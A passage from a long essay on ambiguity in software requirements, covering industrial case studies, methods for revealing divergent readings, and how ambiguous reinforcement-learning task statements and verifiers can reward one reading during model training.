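The water is a meter too high on average, and the pumps run for as long as the waves last. In still water, the program seems fine, because when the level rises steadily, the minimum over the past four seconds passes 100 meters only about two seconds after the mean does. A tester who fills the tank slowly will see the pumps stop and have no reason to suspect a mistake. The mistake would appear only in rough water, probably after the system had gone into use, as the usual view predicts.

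Kamsties and colleagues note that engineers in many other fields would normally take the root mean square, so one reviewer from such a field might have revealed the problem. They describe a danger, however, and don't report an accident. The case shows that a reading shared by a whole team can be dangerous, but not how often that happens.

### The cancelled project

The most detailed evidence against the usual view is *Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements* (de Bruijn and Dekkers, 2010), a case study of a large data-processing system. The project began in December 2007 and was cancelled in May 2009, after an independent test team found more than 100 problems that it classed as blocking. About 80 people had spent more than 40,000 hours in total on the system, compared with an original estimate of 10,000. The contractor was convinced that ambiguous requirements had caused many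 of the problems.

The document certainly was ambiguous. Three outside professionals who each wrote down what the requirements meant differed on 66 of a sample of 102. De Bruijn and Dekkers then looked at the problems themselves. They read all 109 blocking or urgent problems that concerned the requirements, picked out five that looked like the result of ambiguity, and added 35 others at random. They blamed ambiguity for a problem only if it met four conditions:

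- The program satisfied the requirement.
- The testers rejected it because they had a different but also valid reading.
- The testers respected the contractor's freedom to choose a design.
- Clearer wording would have prevented the difference.

Only one of the 40 problems met all four:

| Cause | Problems |
|---|---|
| Contractor accepted that the program was wrong | 27 |
| No requirement covered the matter | 5 |
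| Feature existed, but the testers didn't know about it | 3 |
| Nobody could reproduce the problem | 3 |
| Testers were asking for a new feature | 1 |
| Ambiguous requirement | 1 |

The one case involved a requirement that batch programs finish "within a reasonable time frame" without slowing down the rest of the system. The testers thought the programs took too long, and one engineer spent about three months, or 550 hours, making them faster. That was about 2% of the 30,000 hours by which the project overran its estimate.

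De Bruijn and Dekkers blamed only one of the 40 problems on ambiguity, and it came from a vague word that people had noticed. The contractor knew that "reasonable" was unclear and still didn't know what would count as reasonable at the time of the research. The researchers traced none of the 40 problems to a developer who had taken one reading without realizing there was another.

### How much the cancelled project proves

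Another requirement was that people could control the application by keyboard as well as by mouse. The contractor had built a keyboard interface, but the testers reported that the keyboard didn't work and listed keys that they had expected to do something. De Bruijn and Dekkers decided that both sides understood the requirement in the same way and that the testers didn't know about the existing controls. They also thought the customer had left the details open on purpose. But the testers may have taken the requirement to mean the usual keyboard shortcuts, and the contractor may have taken it to mean only that nobody would need a mouse.

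Misreadings could also have caused some of the 27 problems that the contractor accepted as mistakes. A developer who learns from a test report that the customer meant something else may call his version a bug and fix it without rereading the sentence that misled him. De Bruijn and Dekkers examined 13 of the 27 more closely and found no ambiguity behind them, but for 9 of the 13 they found no requirement that the program had violated. The contractor had accepted the testers' comments as reasonable without much discussion, so its acceptance of a bug is little evidence of the cause.

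Ribeiro objects to the random sampling. Ambiguities may be spread evenly over a document, but the expensive ones may be rare, and a sample can easily miss them. Suppose exactly one of the 104 problems that didn't look suspicious came from a misread requirement. A random sample of 35 would miss it about two times in three. Reading all 109 reports helps to find ambiguities that people argued about, but not misreadings that nobody recognized, because nobody would have argued about them.

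The most important limit is that the contractor knew from the start that the document was unclear. The team held workshops with the customer, budgeted at 180 hours, and drew up an elaborate design. De Bruijn and Dekkers cite Gause's warning about unconscious disambiguation and suggest that the contractor's awareness explains why ambiguity caused so few problems. They expect more harm when people think a document is good, because developers are then less inclined to question it. The project therefore shows what happened when people were alert to ambiguity. Part of the cost may have gone into clarifying the text, but the project's records don't show how much of the overrun this caused.

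On the other hand, the test team had little contact with the developers and judged the program by the original document. It did not know why the developers had read the sentences as they did, and could easily have read them differently. De Bruijn and Dekkers were surprised that this caused so little trouble, and the contractor's caution explains this finding less well than the rest of their evidence.

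Their trial of rewriting gives a rough idea of how much time prevention would have taken. Rewriting five ambiguous requirements took about half a day, and afterwards the reviewers agreed on the meaning of four. At that pace, rewriting all 279 requirements would take about 28 working days, or some 220 hours, less than the 550 hours spent on the slow batch programs. But nobody checked the new wording with the customer, and the fifth requirement stayed ambiguous because of the word "reasonable", which a writer could not have replaced without getting the customer to name a time.

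### Forty projects and 100 defects

*Requirement Ambiguity Not as Important as Expected* (Philippo, Heijstek, Kruiswijk and colleagues, 2013) compared 40 industrial projects and found no correlation between the ambiguity of a project's requirements and its success. One of the co-authors is Berry, who is not a sceptic about the subject as a whole.

A comparison of 40 projects can miss a modest effect, because a correlation has to reach about 0.31 to be statistically significant in a sample that size. Ambiguity could therefore account for almost a tenth of the variation in success without being detected. A team with a poor document may also talk to its customer more, as the contractor on the cancelled project did, which would hide the document's effect. Philippo and colleagues themselves describe nine factors that raise or lower the risk from ambiguity. The comparison also covered ambiguity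 in general, and a document full of loose wording that everyone notices could be safer than one with a single sentence that two people confidently misread.

Philippo and colleagues also traced the causes of individual defects and concluded that ambiguity did not lead to more defects in testing. According to Ribeiro, the project had 205 requirements and was a success, and they blamed ambiguity for 3 of the 100 defects they examined. They estimated that the repairs would cost very little. The project team tested its software continually, which probably helped, since a misreading is easy to correct before anybody has built much on it. Ribeiro repeats the objection that a random sample of defects could miss a rare and expensive one.

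### Eighteen ambiguities that stayed in

To meet this objection, Ribeiro searched requirements documents for ambiguities that a team would probably not have discussed. The documents came from three projects at one large, unnamed company. It had built all three systems for its own business, and they had been in use for a few years. The documents contained 12,054 requirements in 277 pages.

Ribeiro, who had not worked on the projects, searched the documents for words that often cause trouble without anyone noticing. These included "only" and "also", pronouns, words such as "this", phrases such as "if so", plurals, and words such as "all" and "each". For example, "All lights in the room are connected to a single switch" could mean one switch for the whole room or one for each light. Ribeiro found 3,015 such places. Ribeiro used the surrounding text to rule out meanings that made no sense, and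 left out cases that the engineers had discussed in comments or could have settled from their knowledge of the business.

Eighteen persistent ambiguities remained, or about one in every 15 pages. Eleven were unclear references, six involved plurals and one involved "only". The first project had 12 in 40 pages, while the other two had 6 in 237 pages combined. Ribeiro attributes this gap largely to differences in writing style.

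Ribeiro then ranked the ambiguities by how much damage they could do and took the worst to the chief requirements engineer of each project. There was time to discuss only four:

| Project | Ambiguity | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "This", with two readings | Which data structures the system needed |
| 2 | A plural subject, with two readings | The maximum size of a data structure |
| 2 | "This", with five readings | How the system carried out a process |
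| 3 | "All", with two readings | How the system carried out a process |

None of the chief engineers had noticed the ambiguities. They said their teams had all read each sentence the same way, and they knew of no trouble the ambiguities had caused. Ribeiro concluded that, in retrospect, it would have been cheapest for these projects not to look for persistent ambiguities at all.

Ribeiro and Berry (2020), in *The prevalence and severity of persistent ambiguity in software requirements specifications*, stress that they tried hard to disprove the earlier results and failed, which makes the result more persuasive than another random sample would have been. They conclude that people don't notice such ambiguities during requirements work or afterwards, but that a serious requirements process is enough to make everyone involved interpret them the same way.

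The second of those claims goes well beyond the evidence, which is only four cases. Even if one persistent ambiguity in four did serious damage, four chosen at random would include no seriously damaging ones about a third of the time. Ribeiro chose the four that looked worst, which strengthens the evidence, but chose them without knowing the projects, and nobody asked about the other 14.

The claim that the whole team read each sentence the same way also depends on the chief engineers' answers, because Ribeiro did not interview the other team members separately. But a chief engineer who never saw the second reading had no reason to ask colleagues which one they took, so his belief that they agreed with him is the kind that false consensus makes unreliable.

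A chief engineer is a better witness for the other claim, that no trouble followed, because he would probably hear about serious failures in a system that the company uses every day. He could still miss a fault that users had learned to work around, or one recorded as a programming error. In the second project, the problem with one ambiguity never came up because other applications controlled the business process in question.

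Finally, Ribeiro left out ambiguities in which a phrase can attach to either of two parts of a sentence, or in which "and" and "or" can be grouped in two ways, assuming that people know about them and would settle them in discussion. Ezzini and colleagues studied these two structures, and their annotators disagreed without noticing in over a thousand places. The search also could not have found the ambiguity in the pump rule, which is whether the level means an average or a minimum. A search for plurals would flag "pumps" and "seconds", but neither word is the source of the ambiguity.

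### Why a team may read a sentence alike

If the members of a ten-person team, the typical size at Ribeiro's company, each chose independently between two equally likely meanings of a sentence, all ten would choose the same meaning only once in 512 times. If the chief engineers were right that their teams agreed on all four sentences, something the team members shared must have strongly favored one meaning of each.

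Ribeiro thinks the teams understood the requirements because everybody knew the company's norms and business processes, and because there was constant discussion throughout the project. The team on the first project was familiar and comfortable with the language of the document. The chief engineer of the third project thought his team had got the meaning right from experience or common sense, because everyone who read the requirement knew how the business worked.

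Discussion can have this effect even if nobody mentions the ambiguous sentence. For example, a company where one manager's approval has always been enough might have a rule that "all regional managers approve a discount." An outsider may wonder whether every manager has to sign. People on the team have spent months talking about discounts that one manager approved, so only one meaning occurs to them.

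The same process can leave a whole team with the wrong meaning, as the pump engineers found. It worked for Ribeiro's company because the people who wrote the requirements knew the business the software was for. Agreement is safe only if the team's shared assumptions are also true of the place where the system will run.

It may also fail when people share little to begin with. Ribeiro expects more trouble with outsourced work, teams spread over several countries or departments, clients from other industries, and people who speak different first languages. A team can also lose its common understanding when members leave and new ones arrive. De Bruijn and Dekkers suspect that ambiguity does more harm where organizational or political obstacles make it hard for people to talk.

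The Tamagotchi teams had some of these disadvantages. They were students, they had not written the document, and in Munich they could not question the customer. But their results also differ from the industrial ones because the researchers counted differently. In the experiment, the researchers had a list of ambiguities and checked how each team had handled every one. In industry, a misreading counted only if somebody reported a defect and a researcher then traced it to the sentence. If a simulated chicken grew up a day late in a finished product, a customer might not notice or might not mind. The industrial studies are therefore better evidence of how often a misreading caused trouble that anyone recognized than of how often teams misread requirements.

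### Why practitioners still rate ambiguity as severe

Practitioners worry more about ambiguity than these case studies suggest they should. Gentili and Falessi (2025), in *Practitioners’ perceptions on requirements smells*, interviewed 10 experienced people at the Italian branch of the defence company MBDA, then surveyed 58 of its staff about faults in requirements. Participants rated ambiguity and unverifiable requirements the most severe faults, and ambiguity and incompleteness the most frequent.

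These are opinions about a category, and Gentili and Falessi did not measure how ambiguity affected any project. The head of the software engineering department helped choose the interviewees, partly because they had direct experience of trouble with requirements, so the interviews would naturally bring out bad cases. The survey went to the whole department of 122, so it is a better guide to general opinion there, but it still covers only one company.

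Practitioners can only rate the ambiguities they know about, such as a requirement that took three meetings to settle or one that a tester and a developer argued over. Anyone who attended the 180 hours of workshops on the cancelled project would remember them as harm caused by ambiguity, but the workshops would never appear in a list of defects. Practitioners can't remember ambiguities that a whole team read alike without noticing, like Ribeiro's four. The ratings therefore mainly reflect the harm from acknowledged ambiguity and from differences that eventually came to light, while the case studies counted defects, so both could be right.

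The harm a fault can do also depends on the kind of work. Engineers at a defence company may rate a fault as severe because of what it could do once, even if it rarely has any effect. Gentili and Falessi point out that in systems with strict timing requirements, a single fault in a performance requirement could affect a whole project or even people's lives. None of the defect case studies looked at a system where a misread sentence would have had such consequences.

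## Procedures that make readers' differences visible

A team that builds pump controls or weapons must discover that readers understand a sentence differently before the misreading causes an accident. It has to do so while people are still reading the document, when no reader has noticed a problem to report. Several procedures reveal these differences by having each reader write down something definite, such as a number, an explanation or the expected result of a test, so that somebody can compare the answers.

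### Why asking whether a requirement is clear doesn't work

A reviewer who sees only one reading of a requirement will sincerely call it unambiguous. The cancelled data-processing project shows how unreliable such judgments can be. One of the researchers and a software engineer checked the 102 sampled requirements against a list of linguistic ambiguities and agreed that 20 were clear. But according to de Bruijn and Dekkers, the three professionals who wrote down their own interpretations still differed on 10 of those 20 (50%), compared with 55 of the 82 marked as ambiguous (67%).

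Ratings of clarity may do no better. Krauchanka's master's thesis, *Validating Requirements Specification Using Surveys* (2016), tested a multiple-choice survey on three projects at Siemens. For each requirement, a few experts prepared several possible interpretations, and people with different jobs chose the one they thought was meant. In two of the surveys, the experts also rated each requirement from 1 (not clear at all) to 5 (completely clear). The correlation between these ratings and the number of people who chose the intended meaning was 0.08 in one survey and 0.51 in the other. With only ten requirements in each survey, a correlation must reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so neither result shows that the ratings predicted how many people would understand a requirement. Only two people correctly interpreted one requirement that the experts had rated 5.

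The wording of the question can also affect the answer. Farnsworth and colleagues surveyed nearly 1,000 law students about the meaning of statutes. The students' policy preferences strongly biased their answers when they were asked whether a statute was ambiguous to them, but the bias did not appear when they were asked whether ordinary readers would probably read it the same way. A reviewer who wants to finish a project on time may also have a preference, so it is better to ask about other readers. But the reviewer still has to guess, and people tend to overestimate how many others share their reading.

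### The ambiguity poll

Gause and Weinberg's ambiguity poll replaces the guess with a measurement. The chapter that Weinberg posted on Secrets of Consulting describes the idea, which comes down to four steps:

1. Choose a question that has a numerical answer and depends on what the requirement means, such as how much the product will cost to make.
2. Have several informed people read the requirement and write down their answers separately.
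3. Divide the largest answer by the smallest.
4. If the ratio is large, find out what people had in mind, rewrite the requirement and repeat the poll.

Gause and Weinberg tried two extreme cases on large groups. One requirement specified a pencil line, including its length, width and position on the page to a fraction of a millimeter. Everybody drew nearly the same line. The other was "Design a transportation device." About a thousand people had one minute each to think of a device and then estimated what it would cost to manufacture. Their answers ran from $10 to $1.5 billion, a ratio of 150 million to 1. (The chapter gives 1.5 billion to 1, apparently by forgetting to divide by ten.)

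They also used the poll at a company that made precision electrical components and was considering an automated system for catalog requests. The president had heard the system described as both "moderately inexpensive" and "moderately expensive". Fourteen qualified people then separately wrote down cost estimates, which ranged from $15,000 to $3 million. When the president saw the 200-to-1 ratio, he stopped the feasibility study until somebody could produce a clearer requirement.

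A poll like this takes a few minutes and needs no knowledge of linguistics, but it is crude. Estimates can differ because some people are worse at estimating than others, and adding people can only widen the range. A single cost for a whole system does not show which sentence caused the disagreement. Gause and Weinberg suggest other questions, such as how many worker-years the design will take or, for the transportation device, how far it can travel. An estimate of distance is closer to what the requirement means than an estimate of cost.

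Single sentences need an even more specific question. The two readings of the aircraft sentence would cost the same to program, because they differ only in where the programmer puts the brackets. A better question is how many of the eight kinds of aircraft will cause an alert. The answer is three on the narrow reading and five on the wide one. Readers have to settle on a grouping before they can answer, so two people who group the words differently will give different numbers even if both are certain that the sentence is clear. Any difference between the answers to such a question matters, even a ratio of less than 2 to 1, which is far smaller than in the catalog example. A missing alert could also be much more serious than an uncertain budget.

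### Written interpretations

Readers can also explain in their own words what each requirement means. In the study of the cancelled project, the three professionals were experienced, knew the field about as well as the developers, and had never worked on the project. They spent two and a half days reading the 102 requirements, and for each one they wrote down the interpretation they each thought fitted best. They then compared notes for half a day, supporting each interpretation with an argument or example to ensure it was plausible and different from the others. De Bruijn and Dekkers report that the three gave one interpretation of 36 requirements, two of 41 and three of 25.

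Requiring examples is important because a paraphrase can preserve the ambiguity it is supposed to expose. Someone might explain the aircraft sentence as "warn the operator about unfriendly aircraft on unknown missions or about to enter the airspace". Everyone at the meeting could agree with this while grouping the conditions differently. If the person explaining it must also give an example, such as a friendly airliner that causes no alert as it heads for restricted airspace, anyone who thinks the warning covers all aircraft about to enter will object.

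Krauchanka's multiple-choice version makes answers easier to count, but the people who write the choices can offer only the interpretations they have thought of. If they have overlooked the waves in a tank, they will probably offer nothing about average water levels. The survey includes a "None of the above answers" option for such cases, but in the third survey people chose it 22% of the time even though it was never the right answer, so choosing it doesn't reliably show that a meaning was missing. After the first survey, two people complained that the prepared interpretations were themselves ambiguous. Listing possible meanings also makes readers aware of alternatives they would not have noticed in the document, so the method can help find out which meaning people prefer, but it doesn't reproduce ordinary reading well.

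### Test cases

A test case is an input together with the output that a correct system should produce. Berry and colleagues suggest adding test cases to a document to help readers understand it, and give two for the aircraft sentence. In the first, a friendly aircraft should cause no alarm. In the second, a non-friendly aircraft that will enter the airspace within five minutes should cause one. The first rules out the wide reading, but the second fits both readings, so readers would accept it whichever one they had in mind and learn nothing from it.

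Test cases can also show whether readers differ, provided that everyone answers for the same inputs. For the aircraft sentence, somebody lists the eight kinds of aircraft, and each reader separately writes "alert" or "no alert" beside each one. People with different groupings will disagree on two lines. If each reader makes up a single test instead, most will probably choose a non-friendly aircraft, and their answers will agree. Even a kind picked at random would reveal the difference only a quarter of the time.

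Davis's other example shows the same thing with a number. A system must use a small display format "for up to 12 aircraft" and a large one otherwise. Some readers may include 12 in the small format and others may not. They will agree about 11 or 13 aircraft, so the difference appears only if somebody asks about exactly 12.

In Kamsties and colleagues' account of scenario-based reading, an inspector might write test cases and check whether the document contains enough information for them. This should work well for finding missing details, because the inspector gets stuck without them. It works less well for ambiguity, because an inspector who sees only one reading has all the information he thinks he needs. He can learn much more from the test cases if a second person also writes the expected outputs.

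Listing every input is practical only for short sentences. Three yes-or-no conditions give eight combinations, but ten give 1,024. As a shortcut, each reader can propose a few inputs and everyone can fill in the outputs for all of them, so that the whole group considers an odd case even if only one person thought of it. This still depends on somebody thinking of the case that matters. If all the readers picture still water, they will propose steady levels such as 99 and 101 meters, and every interpretation of the pump requirement will give the same output at each level.

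### Reviews that give the reviewer something to do

At the US Naval Research Laboratory, which was redeveloping the flight software for the Navy's A-7E aircraft, reviewers had to show that they understood a document. Parnas and Weiss (1985), in *Active Design Reviews*, complained that ordinary reviewers get too much paper and too little time, and that designers then expect them to raise errors in a large meeting. Anyone who feels unsure or intimidated can stay silent to avoid embarrassment. Subtle mistakes that come from unstated assumptions go unnoticed.

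Their replacement works like this:

- The designers divide the review into narrower ones, such as whether the assumptions about a device are valid, and choose reviewers with the right expertise for each.
- They write a questionnaire for each review, with questions that people can answer only by studying the document. Some ask the reviewer to write a short program that uses the design.
- Each reviewer fills in the questionnaire, and has to justify accepting a decision as well as rejecting one.
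- The designers discuss the answers with each reviewer in meetings of two to four people.

Parnas and Weiss list ambiguity as one of four kinds of error that reviews should find, along with inconsistency, inefficiency and inflexibility. Their questionnaires reveal it because the designers can compare a reviewer's answers with the meaning they intended. For example, a reviewer asked to write a program that turns an instrument by 30 degrees has to decide whether clockwise angles are positive, and the designers will see his choice. Parnas and Weiss say that the technique gave good results over several years, but they invented it. They were also reviewing designs rather than requirements, though nothing in the procedure depends on that.

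Clements (2000), in *Active Reviews for Intermediate Designs*, a note from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, explains the advantage of active reviews by comparing two kinds of review question. Conventional reviewers say whether the performance of each program is adequately specified, while active reviewers write down each program's maximum execution time. Clements warns that yes-or-no questions can undermine a review, because reviewers may answer carelessly or give the designers the answer they want. A reviewer who has to write down a time must at least find one, and if two reviewers write 20 and 50 milliseconds, the team can discover an ambiguity that neither of them noticed.

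Clements also describes a variant for unfinished designs, in which about a dozen future users meet, suggest situations they expect to face, vote for the most important ones and write code together to handle them. This tests whether the design is usable and helps win the group's support for it. It is less suited to finding different readings, because once one person suggests a line of code, the others may adopt that person's reading without noticing that theirs was different.

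### How many readers it takes

Suppose a sentence has several readings, and a fraction p₁ of all possible readers take the first, p₂ the second, and so on. If k people read it independently, the chance that all of them take the first reading is p₁ multiplied by itself k times, or p₁^k. Adding up the same figure for every reading gives the chance that they all agree. The chance that their answers reveal a split is whatever remains:

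1 − (p₁^k + p₂^k + …)

For example, if 80% of readers take the narrow reading of the aircraft sentence and 20% the wide one, the chance that three readers all agree is 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.52, so the chance that they reveal the split is 0.48. Such a split is realistic, since Chantree's judges who thought a phrase was clear divided about 85 to 15 on average. The table also covers people who don't compare their readings and are only asked to report ambiguities. Each is assumed to have a 10% chance of noticing this one, which is roughly how well individual students did in the inspection experiments.

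| Number of readers | Compared, 50/50 split | Compared, 80/20 split | Compared, 95/5 split | Merely asked, each notices 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| 10 | over 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

Three people who compare their readings of an 80/20 sentence have a 48% chance of discovering the ambiguity, compared with 27% for three who are only asked whether the sentence is ambiguous. For the 95/5 sentence, asking works better. Comparison relies on somebody taking the less common reading, so it is the better method only if more people take that reading than notice that there are two. Teams can use both methods, because a reader who is writing down an interpretation can also report a doubt. If noticing is independent of which reading a person takes, three readers who do both will find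 the 80/20 ambiguity about 62% of the time.

The formula assumes that the readers' answers make the difference visible and that whoever compares them recognizes it. It also leaves out the writer, whose reading matters most. Suppose the writer of the aircraft sentence meant the wide reading, which only 20% of readers take. About half the time, three readers will all take the narrow one, and if they compare answers only with each other, they will approve the sentence. If they send their answers to the writer, she will discover the misunderstanding unless all three took the wide reading, which happens less than 1% of the time. Berry and colleagues consider comparison between readers and feedback to the author perhaps the most effective way to find ambiguities.

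### Readers from outside the team

The figures in the table are for people who read independently. Members of the same team don't, because they have sat through the same meetings and use words in the same way. If 95% of a team would take the narrow reading, while people outside it split 80/20, then the 95/5 column applies to the team, and three of its members will reveal the ambiguity only 14% of the time. Replacing one of them with an outsider doubles this to 28%, and replacing two raises it to 39%, about the same as the 40% for ten team members.

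If everybody on a team reads a requirement the same way, as the software engineers did with the pump requirement, then p₁ is 1. The formula then gives a zero chance of revealing the ambiguity, however many of them compare answers, so only an outsider can reveal it.

Outsiders should know the subject but not the project, because someone who knows neither will produce differences that come from ignorance. In two of Krauchanka's surveys, people from other projects interpreted requirements about as well as those on the project. In the third, they understood only 1.5 out of ten on average, and one of them chose "None of the above answers" nine times. But that survey had few responses, since 45% of the people in it never answered. Krauchanka also found no connection between people's occupations and how many requirements they interpreted correctly, and concluded that a survey should include as many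 occupations as possible. That is sensible advice, but the result doesn't establish it, because it covers only how many requirements people got right, not whether people in different occupations got the same ones right.

Outsiders will raise some questions that any team member could answer in a sentence. Answering them takes a little time, but the answers are often worth adding to the document, since the next programmer to join the project will also be an outsider. The readers also need to work separately until they have written their own answers. If the same engineer gives them all a short introduction to the project, it could pass on the assumption that the outsiders were there to question.

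In recent work on code generation, researchers use a language model in place of human readers. They have it write several programs from the same requirement, run the programs on the same inputs, and treat any difference in the outputs as a sign of possible ambiguity. This takes little effort, and it forces a choice between readings, as comparing test cases does. But programs from one model are not independent readings, because they share the habits and gaps that come from its training. Taking more samples only gives a better estimate of how often that model produces each reading. If 99% of a model's programs follow the narrow reading of the aircraft sentence, ten programs will reveal the wide one about 10% of the time. If 20% of people take the wide reading, ten independent people would reveal it 89% of the time. The outputs may also differ because one program has an ordinary bug. A difference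 is worth investigating, but agreement among the programs is weak evidence that people would agree. Using several different models may help, although they learn from much of the same text.

### Cost and where to start

Comparing interpretations is slow. On the cancelled project, three professionals each spent three days on 102 requirements, or about 42 minutes of work per requirement. At that rate, 100 requirements would take 70 hours. If repairing a defect in testing takes 14 hours, as in the earlier example, the exercise has to prevent five defects to save as much time as it takes. De Bruijn and Dekkers traced only one of 40 problems on that project to ambiguity, so this is far from certain. Krauchanka limited each survey to ten requirements because Siemens employees were reluctant to give more than 30 to 40 minutes. If ten people each spend 35 minutes on a survey, the total is 35 minutes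 per requirement, plus a workshop to prepare the choices, but each requirement has ten readers instead of three.

A team with limited time must choose between using more readers per sentence and covering more sentences. If a sentence has two possible readings, three people are one and a half times as likely as two to reveal a split, so groups of two and three find the same number of splits per reader on average. After the third, each extra reader adds less. Suppose 80% of readers interpret each ambiguous sentence one way and 20% the other. Thirty readings would then reveal an average of 4.8 splits if two or three people read each sentence, but only 2.7 if ten people read each of three sentences. Two or three readers are therefore enough for most of a document, and larger groups make sense for a few sentences where a mistake would be very serious.

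Choosing those sentences is hard, because the ones that look unclear are not necessarily the ones people read differently. Krauchanka counted words and phrases that often indicate ambiguity, such as "it", "if needed" and "as much as possible", and compared the counts with how many people understood each requirement. The correlations in the three surveys were −0.3, 0.03 and −0.11, whereas a useful word list would give a strongly negative correlation. Some short requirements contained none of the listed words, but people still interpreted them differently.

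It's more useful to start from the consequences of a misreading. *Two Cheers For Ambiguity* (2008), an article on testing software against requirements, advises readers to look for the ambiguity that matters, ask plenty of questions and watch for people who give different answers. A team following this advice would begin with requirements that could hurt somebody if misread, or that different groups will build separately, such as the checksum rule that the networking students read in seven ways. Rules that apply only in unusual conditions should also come early, since ordinary testing may never exercise them. Berry and colleagues recommend comparing interpretations only when missing the ambiguities would cost at least as much as finding them. They mention that engineers did this for part of the International Space Station requirements, with each interpretation written as a formal specification.

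To judge a whole document, a team needs a random sample instead. Krauchanka recommends drawing some requirements from every chapter and every author, because different engineers may have written them under different pressure. If readers differ on six out of ten sampled requirements, the document needs more work before anyone builds from it. If they differ on none, it is probably in better shape, but a sample of ten from 300 requirements has only a 1 in 30 chance of including any particular dangerous one.

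## Reinforcement learning tasks that authors and reviewers judge clear

People who write tasks for training AI models are writing requirements for a reader that can't ask them for clarification. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a verifier (usually a set of tests) scores each attempt, and training makes the behavior behind the high scores more likely. Authors and reviewers can miss ambiguity in a task statement for the same reasons they miss it in other requirements, but the verifier will accept only one of the readings, however many attempts the model makes.

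### From one reading to a verifier

An author typically writes the statement, a reference solution that shows the task is possible, and the verifier. Many coding tasks come from existing software. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, describes making tasks from pull requests, which are changes that programmers have proposed to a shared project. Each task consists of the project's code before the change, an instruction that describes the change without giving away the solution, an isolated environment in which the project's tests can run, and a verifier that must fail on the original code and pass with the reference solution. *CodeMidas* (2026) describes a similar method, in which the verifier stays outside the model's environment until grading and the reward is all or nothing. The model has only the statement and the code to work from.

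Suppose an author writes the task "For each month, report the average number of orders per customer" for a shop's database. The shop has 10 customers, and four of them placed a total of 12 orders in March. Dividing by those four gives 3 and dividing by all 10 gives 1.2, and a shop could reasonably want either number.

The author is thinking of customers who ordered something. She queries the orders table, which lists only those customers, gets 3, and puts 3 in the verifier. The usual check succeeds because the starting code, which produces no report, fails and her solution passes. If she had been thinking of all customers, her solution and verifier would both have used 1.2, and the check would still have succeeded. The check has the same weakness as Naur's proof, since it shows only that the solution and the verifier agree, which they do because one person wrote both with one reading in mind.

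Tests can also be too narrow in other ways. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) has language models write the tests after the reference solution, and warns that such tests can easily fit that one solution and reject other valid ones. Its developers therefore instruct the model to challenge each test before keeping it, and to treat a test as too specific if it rejects a legitimate solution. This should catch tests that require one way of writing the code, but it won't catch the error in the shop task if every solution the model tries also divides by the number of customers who ordered.

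The reviewer reads the statement, the solution and the verifier. If he opens the solution first, he sees a query on the table of orders and an answer of 3, and when he gets to the statement, he already reads "per customer" the way the solution does. In the laboratory studies, context left only one meaning of a word active within about a second, and a worked answer is a very strong context. Nobody seems to have tested this on task reviewers. The overhearers in Keysar and Henly's experiment knew what the speaker meant and were still not generally overconfident, but they were judging whether one listener understood, which is a more specific question than whether a statement is clear.

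Reviewers must eventually see the tests to tell whether any of them demands something that the statement never mentions, but they can read the statement first. A reviewer who works out 1.2 for March from the statement will be surprised when the solution gives 3.

### Why the pass rate doesn't reveal the problem

Suppose that 60% of a model's attempts at the shop task follow the author's reading. The model gets the right answer in 90% of those attempts and in none of the others, because the verifier accepts only 3. It therefore passes 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of the time. A clear task that is simply harder could have the same pass rate. If the model is equally competent on both readings, 100 attempts at each task would look like this:

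| | Ambiguous task | Clear but harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 54 | 54 |
| Fail with a correct answer to the other reading | 36 | 0 |
| Fail through ordinary mistakes | 10 | 46 |

Ordinary mistakes tend to produce different answers, as when one attempt counts cancelled orders and another assigns orders to the wrong month. But the 36 attempts that followed the other reading all report 1.2 for March, so sorting the failed attempts by answer reveals the cluster.

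Failed attempts can agree even when a task isn't ambiguous. A model may make the same real mistake every time, and if the author's own answer is wrong, all the correct attempts will fail with the same result. Either way, somebody needs to look at the task. How easy an ambiguity is to notice also depends on how many attempts follow the author's reading. If only 1% do, the model passes less than 1% of the time and the task looks extremely hard, although nearly all the failures agree. If 99% do, the model passes 89% of the time and nothing looks wrong. The ambiguity then does little harm to this model, but more of the next model's attempts may follow another reading.

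Developers often filter tasks by whether a strong model can solve them. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) gave the model GPT-5.4 two attempts at each task that had passed an earlier check, and removed the tasks it failed both times. If GPT-5.4 passed the shop task 54% of the time, the task would survive this filter 79% of the time (1 − 0.46²), as often as a clear task with the same pass rate.

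### What training then rewards

Yao and colleagues trained models with group relative policy optimization, a common method that compares a group of attempts at the same task. Each attempt gets a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the behavior in an attempt more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative.

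Yao and colleagues used groups of eight attempts. In a typical group for the shop task, four might pass, three might correctly compute 1.2, and one might contain a bug. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each pass gets +1 and each failure gets −1. Training therefore discourages the three sound queries as much as the faulty one.

If training continues until every attempt follows the author's reading, the pass rate will rise from 54% to 90%. The model will have learned only which reading this verifier accepts, although the rise will look like an improvement in its database skills.

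How widely the model applies that lesson to other tasks depends on the authors. If their readings vary haphazardly from task to task, the effects may largely cancel out. If they share a habit, such as taking the expected answer from whichever table is easiest to query, the model can learn the habit and apply it to requests from users who meant something else. The reward also gives the model no reason to mention the ambiguity. An attempt that adds "I counted only customers who placed an order" scores the same as one that doesn't, and an attempt that stops to ask a question scores nothing. These effects follow from how the reward works, but nobody seems to have measured their size.

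*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models, makes a broader version of this point. It argues that any verifier is only a proxy for what people intend, that intent is by nature underspecified, and that training widens the gap between the verifier and the intent.

### What auditors found in published task sets

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are sets of tasks used to measure models rather than train them. Benchmark tasks have the same parts as reinforcement learning tasks, and auditors have been able to examine them. The best documented benchmark is SWE-bench, in which a model gets a report of a problem in one of 12 open-source Python projects and has to change the code to fix it. The hidden tests that check the change come from the pull request that originally solved the problem.

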